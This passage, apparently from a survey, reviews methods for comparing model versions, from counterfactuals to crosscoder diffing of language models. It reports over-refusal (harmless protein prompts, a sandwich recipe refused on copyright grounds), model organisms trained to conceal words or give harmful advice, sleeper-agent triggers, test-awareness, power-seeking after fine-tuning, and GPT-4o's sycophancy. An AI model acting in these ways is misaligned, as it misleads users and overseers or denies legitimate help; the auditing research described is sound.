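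The method chooses which pairs of counterfactuals to show by ranking inputs on how much the two differ. To save computation, it replaces each counterfactual with the gradient of the model's output, which indicates the direction of the nearest boundary. In a test on house prices, the researchers trained the old version only on areas with little nitrogen oxide pollution and the new version on all areas. As expected, the counterfactuals differed almost only in the pollution feature. A test on motion sensor data also gave plausible results, but the correct answer was unknown.

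The same paper shows how an operator can keep selected explanations valid during an update. If the bank has told an applicant that $5,000 more income would be enough, it can add a copy of the applicant with that higher income to the training data, labelled "approve". This makes the new version more likely to approve the applicant at that income, though a smaller increase might also become enough.

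*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, by Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), replaces individual counterfactuals with one shared alteration per group. An algorithm called GLANCE finds a counterfactual for every data point, then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until a chosen number remains. Groups are similar if their centres are close and their alterations point the same way. The method runs GLANCE on both versions of the model and matches each old group to the new group with the nearest centre.

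Stępka and Stefanowski tested the method on artificial data with two features and clearly separated groups. In one test, two groups swapped labels and the others stayed the same. The old and new versions classified about half of all points differently, including every point in the two swapped groups. The shared alterations reversed direction. Changes in the average features of each class could not have shown whether the groups had moved or been relabelled. Stępka and Stefanowski argue that the counterfactuals show they were relabelled. But the data would look exactly the same if two groups of the same size and shape had traded places and kept their labels, so the method can show that the model now classifies these regions differently, but not which change occurred.

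In another test, one group disappeared from the data. The two versions agreed on practically every point, so a difference model would have had nothing to describe. The group comparison showed which group was missing and also found moderate changes in the other groups' alterations. Stępka and Stefanowski interpret these changes as a shift in the model's reasoning. This interpretation is uncertain because their counterfactual generator favours places where data are common, so it may produce different counterfactuals when a group disappears, even if the boundary hasn't moved.

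### Putting the differences into words

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses a language model to describe the differences between the two versions. This language model receives a sample of inputs with both versions' answers, the meaning of each feature, and instructions to state the ranges of values where the answers differ. To measure how informative the description is, *VERBA* gives it to a second language model along with new inputs and one version's answers, and has that model predict the other version's answers.

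Doda and colleagues trained logistic regressions, decision trees and small neural networks on three small datasets about blood donors, diabetes and cars. They then randomly changed the models' parameters to create pairs with similar accuracy. Four language models from 2024 wrote the descriptions. For pairs that disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs, the second language model correctly predicted 60% to 83% of all answers, and 47% to 72% of those on inputs where the pair disagreed.

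Copying the known version's answers would have been right for 75% to 80% of all inputs. The second model's predictions were more than 80% accurate in only 9 of the 36 combinations of language model, classifier and dataset, and less than 75% accurate in 14. Copying would miss every difference, so the descriptions do contain information, but they also led the second model to predict differences that did not exist. In the combination with the highest overall accuracy, decision trees for blood donors, the second model correctly predicted 70% of the differing answers and 86% of the matching ones, so about 40% of the differences it predicted were false.

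Including the text of both decision trees in the prompt raised overall accuracy to 80–91%, and accuracy on cases the two trees classified differently to 66–82%. Including the weights of logistic regressions or neural networks, which are harder to read, improved accuracy little or not at all.

These scores don't show that a person would understand the descriptions. One published example describes two models as diverging when the time since a donor's last donation is between −90 and −65 months. Doda and colleagues had rescaled the data, so the numbers are no longer in months. A language model can match them to inputs rescaled the same way, but a blood bank couldn't use them.

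### The choice of inputs

Every comparison described here depends on the inputs the operator chooses. The debt limit changes 6% of decisions at this bank, but it might change 20% at a bank that lends mainly to recent graduates with student loans. The disagreement region is the same at both banks, and only the share of applicants inside it differs. A disagreement rate therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

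If two versions agree on 1,000 randomly drawn applications, the operator can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of applications of that kind. This bound does not apply to other kinds of applications. Checking every possible input is usually infeasible. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), it is NP-hard even to decide whether one decision tree always gives the same answers as a given ensemble of trees. This means no known algorithm can solve every such problem in a reasonable time.

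Rida and colleagues compare the two versions on the pooled training data because they assume that the interesting differences lie where data occur. This excludes impossible applicants, but flexible models often reproduce their training labels almost perfectly, so two versions that learned from the same old applications may agree on these more often than on new ones. An operator who wants to know how an update will affect future customers should therefore use recent inputs that neither version was trained on, and add rare but important cases.

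### Disagreement from retraining alone

Two models can disagree even if nothing in the world changed. Rida and colleagues mention that training on a single dataset can produce many models with similar performance but different underlying patterns, which researchers call model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. The model that training produces can depend on the random starting point or on which records are in the sample. So part of any difference between an old version and a retrained one may have nothing to do with drift.

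This noise is easy to mistake for a meaningful change because it is concentrated in close decisions, the only ones that slight variations in a model's scores can reverse. If the bank's model approves most people with incomes above $30,000, retraining will mainly affect applicants near that amount. A difference model may then produce a rule such as "income between $29,000 and $31,000", and this rule may also hold for new applications. Held-out data can confirm that the two versions disagree in that range, but not that drift caused the disagreement.

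To separate the two causes, the operator can train several more models on the old data, with different random starting points and resampled records, and measure how often they disagree in each region. Suppose that near the income border these models disagree about 30% of applicants and the old and new versions disagree about 32%, while above the debt limit the figures are 2% and 67%. The difference near the border is then mostly retraining noise, and the difference above the debt limit is a real change. Rida and colleagues altered the later data in every scenario, so their results don't show how many rules DeltaXplainer would report after retraining on a stream without drift.

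The explanation itself adds noise. Stępka and Stefanowski had to replace GLANCE's original counterfactual generator because different random seeds produced very different groups. Trees and rules can be unstable too. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (2019) warns that small changes in the data can lead to a very different explanation of the same model, and measures this by building ten trees from resampled data and comparing all 45 pairs. An operator can test a difference model the same way. If the debt limit appears in all ten trees and an age limit in only two, the age limit is probably due to chance in the sampling.

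## What do comparisons of language model versions reveal?

A difference model can describe changes in a bank's loan decisions using features such as income and debt, but a language model has no short list of meaningful features. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an operator would learn almost nothing from a rule such as "the versions differ when the fourteenth token is 'not'." Its output is also text, so two versions may word most answers differently even when nothing important has changed. Researchers therefore first have to find features that a person can understand, either inside the network or in its answers.

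Model diffing compares the internal activations or outputs of two versions of a neural network to find how they differ. Most studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. A common example is chat-tuning, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning, possibly because networks represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in. Researchers commonly assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, as with the concept vectors for images, and that only a few concepts are active at once.

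A sparse autoencoder is a small network that uses these assumptions to split activations into readable parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds the activations h(x) for a text x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h(x) ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the direction of latent j, fⱼ(x) is how strongly the text activates it, and b is a constant. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and gives it a label, such as "requests for a recipe".

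Two autoencoders trained separately on two versions would produce two dictionaries with no reliable match between their entries. The crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, instead learns one dictionary for both versions. Each latent has a single activation fⱼ(x) but two directions, uⱼ for the old version and vⱼ for the new one:

ĥ₀(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · uⱼ and ĥ₁(x) = b₁ + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · vⱼ.

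In its original form, the crosscoder minimises

‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + μ · Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · (‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖).

The first two terms measure how badly the dictionary reproduces each version's activations. The third is a sparsity penalty, weighted by μ, that keeps the number of active latents small.

If only the new version uses a concept, the old version's direction for it should have a length near zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort latents by a measure that compares the two lengths:

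Δⱼ = ½ · [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖)].

A latent counts as old-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and new-only if Δ is at least 0.9. For example, lengths of 0.1 for the old model and 2 for the new one give a Δ of 0.975, so the latent is new-only. Lengths of 0.9 and 1 give 0.55, so the latent is shared.

The measure does not capture changes of direction. Research notes in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread point out that a shared latent also indicates a difference if its two directions differ. In those experiments, such latents often responded only to specific contexts, typically a single token.

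### How a shared concept can look new

The sparsity penalty can produce new-only latents for concepts that both versions have. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this happens.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a length of 1 to the new version's activations and 0.3 to the old version's whenever it is active, and μ is 0.6. Shortening a direction raises the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty, and for an activation of 1 their sum is smallest when each direction is shortened by μ/2, or 0.3. The new version's direction then has length 0.7 and the old version's has length 0, so the latent is classed as new-only, although the old version has the concept at 30% of the new version's strength.

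In the other case, latent decoupling, other latents represent a concept in the old version. Suppose the concept is equally strong in both versions. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when its activation is 1. A new-only latent and an old-only latent that always activate together reproduce the same activations with the same total penalty, so the crosscoder's objective does not favor the shared latent.

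To find such cases, Minder and colleagues use latent scaling. For each supposedly new latent, they calculate the multiple β₀ of its new direction that best fits the old version's activations, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖β · fⱼ(xᵢ) · vⱼ − h₀(xᵢ)‖².

They calculate β₁ in the same way for the new version. The ratio β₀/β₁ is near 0 if only the new version has the concept and near 1 if both have it equally. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3. Applying the calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which artifact occurred. A concept lost to shrinkage remains in the error, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction.

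The remedy is to enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch of texts, with a fixed average number per text. Because BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, a weak direction in the old version doesn't shrink to zero. A decoupled pair also takes up two places in that fixed number, where a shared latent would take up one.

Minder and colleagues tested both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after chat-tuning. The original kind classed 3,176 latents as new-only, but most of them failed the latent scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's new-only latents passed. The team found similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medicine.

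### What chat-tuning added

Many of the new-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder concern situations that an assistant has to handle and a base model does not. One activates when a user states something false. Another responds mainly to questions about the model itself, activating at 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and at 15.7 for "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusals but have different triggers. A latent for unethical content based on stereotypes activates at 47.9 when a user expresses dislike of French people but does not activate when a user asks how to build a bomb. Another responds to requests for harmful instructions.

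Because a readable label doesn't prove that a latent affects behaviour, Minder and colleagues tested the effect of selected latents. They added them to the old version's activations, ran the result through the new version's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token predictions still were from the new version's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than the others.

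An operator who reads every latent in the dictionary would still miss much of what distinguishes the versions. Using all latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over whole responses, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

About 40% of the new-only latents activated mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the new version's activations at these positions alone closed at least as much of the gap as the most chat-specific half of the latents did. A comparison on ordinary web text, which lacks these markers, could miss part of the change.

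Minder and colleagues caution that their method can't show whether chat-tuning created a concept or only changed when an existing one becomes active. Their main analysis is also limited to one layer of a small model.

### Finding a narrow change

Chat-tuning affects almost every answer, but an update that changes one small area of behaviour is harder to find, because crosscoder training favours the latents that most reduce the average reconstruction error. Suppose one latent reduces the squared error by 1 on 10% of tokens, and another reduces it by 4 on one token in 10,000. The average reductions are 0.1 and 0.0004, so training will favour the common latent even if the rare one controls a dangerous behaviour.

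Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the objective that rewards the dictionary for reproducing the difference between the versions:

‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σⱼ fⱼ · (vⱼ − uⱼ)‖².

They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and exclude these from the sum, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. To make the difference easier to see, they collect answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from each version, and run both versions on these texts, which supply about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

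The team tested the method on ten model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately given an unusual trait. Two had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. One hinted at the word "gold" while concealing it, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The other six had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, which also made them behave badly on other topics.

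For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three latents with the most one-sided lengths and tested them by steering, adding or subtracting a latent's direction in the activations while the model generates text. They counted a success if a latent produced or suppressed the trained behaviour and the texts that activated it most fitted that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and an earlier design with designated shared latents succeeded on six. The paper's totals show four successes for each of two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, but its list for one of them has five.

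The models trained on harmful advice had two important latents. One controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones. Adding the other latent increased harmful advice, and subtracting it reduced such advice, though less strongly. This latent also produced harmful advice in the original models, which normally gave none. Fine-tuning had apparently activated an existing tendency, so a latent can have very one-sided lengths without representing a new concept.

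Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they calculate it from the number of models in which the method found nothing, which measures misses. They also write that in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour. An auditor who did not know what to look for would have had to rule out the other two.

They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare two versions trained on equivalent data with different random seeds, which would differ in many ways that don't matter.

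### Traces of training in unrelated text

In narrowly fine-tuned models, a much simpler calculation can reveal the topic of the training data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 random web texts and average the difference h₁ − h₀ at each of the first five tokens. They translate the average into words with Patchscope, a technique that inserts a vector into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "Culinary". When they used the average difference to steer a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

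The team scored the method with a GPT-5 agent that received these results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions. Another language model, which knew the correct answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that nothing was correct. For false facts, a 2 required the general topic, such as baking, and higher grades required specific claims. The tests covered 33 model organisms of the same four types that Delta-Crosscoder used, with five runs each.

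| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually identified the topic but got the details in fewer than a third of the models.

Overfitting probably causes these traces. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by shifting its activations towards baking on every input, including unrelated ones. To test this, the researchers removed the shift from three models. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

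Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. The models had learned from 40,000 texts about false facts, and adding just 4,000 unrelated texts made a large difference. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one Llama model, the smallest addition reduced the traces to the level of an untreated model, but the Llama model also learned the false facts less well.

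For this reason, the team doubts that such test models resemble ordinary updates, which use large and varied datasets. Ordinary chat-tuning left few or no readable traces. In another experiment, the researchers compared a base model with a version that had been chat-tuned and then narrowly fine-tuned. The agent identified the narrow topic about as well as before, so the small final training step had masked the much broader change from chat-tuning.

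The same doubt applies to Delta-Crosscoder's perfect result, which comes from models of this kind. When a language model graded how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning, Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the simple average on three of the four types and worse on the preference for cats. It did so without an agent that questions the models, so its output may be more informative on its own. But little evidence yet shows how either method performs on a subtle change within a broad update.

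### Comparing models with different architectures

A new model may have a different architecture from its predecessor, with activation vectors of a different dimension and a different tokenizer. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's is then impossible. A crosscoder can still compare them because its directions for the two models can differ in dimension, but it tends to learn shared latents, which reduce the error for both models at once.

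*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B, and shared latents. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's exclusive latents and the shared ones, so an exclusive latent's decoder vector has a length of exactly zero in the other model. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had on average 11% of their combined decoder length on the Qwen side.

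Reserving latents for one model doesn't guarantee that the concepts they represent are exclusive to that model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, a crosscoder with reserved latents found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

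Real models have no list of correct answers, so the researchers tested whether a latent's effect could be transferred. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. The dedicated latents received the highest exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder did.

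In Qwen, the method found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but adding the latent produced propaganda and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. In Llama, a latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model revealed a latent in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

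The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, since earlier research had suggested looking for the political ones. The researchers found all these latents by filtering automatic labels for potentially concerning topics and then testing the candidates. They write that most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screening.

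The results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or numbers of exclusive latents, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent appeared four times. Narrower latents, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. An auditor who trains one crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference by chance.

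An exclusive latent also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may well represent the Communist Party's positions, but without a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

### Comparing how two vision models group images

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares vision models without learning a dictionary. For each image, the method ranks all other images by how close they are to it in each model's activations. It then searches for groups of images that are close together in one model but not in the other. The method divides each difference in rank by the smaller rank, so a change from 1 to 101 counts far more than one from 500 to 600.

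One test compared two stages of training of a network that recognises the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. The earlier version was 94% accurate and the later one 98%. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind the concept charts for drifting images, gave almost the same example images for both versions, because it picks the images that express each concept most clearly and the versions differed mainly on ambiguous ones. The new method showed images that the earlier version grouped together and the later one separated.

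Kondapaneni and colleagues measure success by the share of displayed image pairs that are closer in one model than in the other. Their method selects images by almost the same criterion, so the measure favours it over methods designed for other purposes.

### Comparing only the answers

All the methods above need access to the models' activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with the two versions' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

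In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The other method runs all the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, selects the latents that activate more often on one version's answers than on the other's, and turns those latents into hypotheses.

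A language model then judged every hypothesis on answers to 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts for which the described behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis is right about which version shows the behaviour. Earlier work often combined the two by subtracting the share of wrong cases from the share of right ones. A hypothesis that applies to only 10% of prompts but is always right, and may describe a rare but serious fault, then scores 0.10. A hypothesis that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing, gets the same score.

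The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons, and other language models rated their hypotheses as about equally interesting. The plain pipeline gave more abstract hypotheses than the autoencoder-based method. In one comparison, it described a version as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder-based method described the same behaviour as more frequent use of pipe and hyphen characters.

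That comparison used two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model the researchers could access only through its public interface. Both methods found undocumented changes in style. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical formulas from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Another comparison used a model trained on risky financial advice. The pipeline hypothesized that this model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but it was right in all of those cases. With fewer or less suitable prompts, the pipeline could easily have missed this change. It also found that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, a change that the autoencoder-based method missed.

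In the third case, the model was trained to respond as if its user were a woman. Neither method found this behaviour, but both detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter and sometimes incomplete answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have elicited the behaviour, and even those rarely did. Kempf and colleagues think access to activations could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this. Their measures also cover only the hypotheses a method produces, so they don't show how many differences it missed.

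### Use by AI laboratories

According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how signs that the model recognised when it was being tested emerged during training. Stage-wise model diffing, an earlier method from the Transformer Circuits Thread, follows the latents of one dictionary through successive rounds of fine-tuning. In experiments, it isolated the latents behind "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026.

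In March 2026, the dedicated feature crosscoder was still a research tool that Jiralerspong and Bricken had not yet applied to frontier models (*A “diff” tool for AI*, Anthropic, 2026). They suggest that it could check each update before release, and mention the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered users excessively. It is uncertain whether the method would have caught this, because the update was a new version of an existing model, and in their preliminary experiments the method had difficulty comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version.

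## Could localization show which value-relevant concepts an updated AI system treats differently?

Value-relevant concepts are those whose application affects what a system treats as acceptable, such as harm, consent and honesty. An update that changes what a chatbot accepts as consent can affect other people, while one that adds tables to its answers is usually harmless. No published study appears to have tested directly whether localization methods can identify which value-relevant concepts a real update changed, although several have tested parts of the problem.

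### Representation, application and weight

Suppose a chatbot helps users publish photographs, including photographs of other people. An update could change its treatment of consent in three ways.

| What changes | Example | How an analyst could see it |
|---|---|---|
| How the system represents the concept | The old version's activations separate "agreed" from "did not object", and the new version's do not | Compare activations with probes or a crosscoder |
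| Which cases it applies the concept to | The new version counts a friend's silence as consent, and the old one did not | Give both versions the same borderline cases and look for rules that describe where they differ |
| How much weight it gives the concept | Both versions recognise that the friend agreed, but the new one refuses because the photograph is embarrassing | Change one consideration at a time in otherwise identical prompts |

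A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations.

A single changed answer can't distinguish the last two rows. If the new version refuses to publish a photograph, it may have stopped counting the friend's reply as consent, or it may now give consent less weight. The analyst can ask both versions whether the friend consented. If their answers match but their decisions differ, a change in weight is more likely. However, a version's answer to the direct question may not match the judgement behind its decision.

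The analyst can measure the weight of consent by comparing prompts that differ only in whether the friend agreed. Suppose the old version publishes 20% of the photographs without consent and 80% with it. Consent then adds 2.8 on the log-odds scale. If the new version publishes 10% and 64%, consent still adds 2.8, so the new version is stricter overall but gives consent the same weight. If it publishes 20% and 50%, consent adds 1.4, half as much as before. This calculation assumes that considerations add up on the log-odds scale, which the analyst would have to check by testing more combinations of them.

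Models can change their overall strictness without much change in how they rank their moral priorities. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared models' moral judgements across languages. Models judged more leniently in Chinese, but their priorities stayed in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The same comparison would work for two versions of a model.

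### A test with 40 concepts

An analyst could start with the answers that changed. Suppose she chooses 40 concepts, writes 250 prompts for each and gives all 10,000 prompts to the system before and after the update. On the consent prompts, 20 answers change from compliance to refusal and 5 change from refusal to compliance. The other 225 stay the same, so they give no information about the direction of change.

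If the update had no effect, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. The exact paired test therefore gives the probability that 25 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5, which is 0.004. With 40 concepts, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so the result for consent is not significant, though a split of 21 to 4 would have been.

With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, 80 answers would change one way and 20 the other, giving a p-value of about one in a billion. With 250 prompts, a real change of this size would pass only about 40% of the time, so a failure is weak evidence that the version treats consent the same way as before.

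A pass would show that answers to prompts of this kind had shifted towards refusal by more than chance explains. It would not show whether the representation, the application or the weight had changed, or whether consent was responsible. If many of the prompts mention medical treatment, the new version may simply have become more cautious about medicine. Prompts that are identical except for the consent would help rule this out.

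The test can also miss a change with no overall direction. If the new version accepts silence as consent but no longer accepts a parent's permission, 13 answers might change one way and 12 the other. To find such a change, the analyst has to compare the total number of changed answers with the number that change when she asks the same version twice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while GPT answers collected days apart agreed only 85.6% of the time. At the Claude rates, an unchanged version would give 3 to 6 different answers out of 250, so the 25 changes in the example would be a clear sign of change. At the GPT rate, they would not be, because an unchanged version would give about 36.

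The 250 prompts must also be independent. If they are 50 questions in five wordings each, the 25 changed answers could come from only five questions. If four of those five changed towards refusal, the p-value would be 0.38.

### Changes in refusals and opinions

The closest real example of this test is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 groups of three, each with the same task but different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or similar agent under special controls. With Opus 4.7, 23 prompts changed from an answer to a refusal and none changed the other way. Chance would produce such a one-sided split about once in four million tests.

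This study also located the change. Of the 23 new refusals, 21 concerned harmless proteins, and the new version was no better at recognising the dangerous ones. This looks like a change in which cases count as harmful. But 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the company's high refusal rates to its interface as a whole rather than to the models' weights. The change could therefore be in a safety filter around the model instead of in the model itself.

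*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) located a change by topic and date. Its system regularly queries models about Wikipedia content and records their refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for content related to Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while the rates for related topics stayed fairly stable. OpenAI had not documented this change. This narrows the search to one topic, but the figures don't show what about these requests led to the refusals.

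Other comparisons only detect a change. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models that accept images and text. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often, while the newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. The study's harm scale puts refusals in the lowest category, so a version's average harm score can rise just because it answers more questions.

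In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' opinions changed during training. They asked models 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers per question. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and agreed with human judgement on 92% of a sample of 100. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between two points in training.

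The first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, had a large and early effect. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written examples, raised the probability of support by 0.15 and hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer. Both shifts were toward the most common stance in the training data, since 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the sampled Alpaca answers were supportive.

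The second stage trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Bhatia and colleagues report that this training caused minimal drift with standard data, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values. But in their results on climate change, one algorithm raised the probability of support by 0.27, more than Alpaca did on immigration.

The study located drift by topic and training stage, which does not show which concepts the model treats differently. A model could become more supportive of immigration because it gives more weight to fairness, gives less weight to economic risks, or has learned to agree with the premise of a question.

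### Changes inside the model

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to individual concepts. The term describes models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then behave badly on unrelated topics. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million latents:

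1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, and calculated each latent's average activation in both versions.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased.
3. They steered the original model with the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent. Subtracting these latents from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.
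4. They interpreted the ten latents by reading the texts that activated them most.

The strongest latent responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona". Its increase in activation distinguished all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, since it was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad health advice or insecure code and the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above 0% only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

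The method located the change in the model's activations, but it found a type of character rather than a concept such as harm. The autoencoder was trained using the model's original training data, so it could show that fine-tuning activated an existing latent more strongly, but not that a concept's representation had changed. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case because they already knew about the bad behaviour and had prompts that produced it.

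*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. Only 7% to 27% of the latents changed, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change. Latents for jailbreaks (requests to bypass a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation became more active in all four models.

Even a latent that clearly concerns values may combine several concepts. In Kassem and colleagues' models, the latent that controlled refusals responded to words about consent and harm, but also to apologies, politeness and phrases such as "not able". An auditor who found that this latent had changed would not know whether the model now treated consent differently.

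*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared answers and activations in the same models. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful from none to all. He tested whether they sought resources or power for themselves, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. Two samples of answers from the same model showed no difference, as they should.

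Harmful training made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Kaplan notes that a single overall score would not have shown this, because the change was concentrated in particular dimensions. In a preliminary run with seven dimensions, the overall score did not change. He chose two dimensions from that run and wrote new questions for them, so that he would not test for the change on the same data he had used to choose the dimensions.

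One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training data was harmful, but its activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily too. Below 90%, comparing answers with reasoning on, the usual setting, would have missed a change that was clear in the activations.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

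OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. These behaviours are consistent with an update that gave users' approval more weight than honesty or users' welfare.

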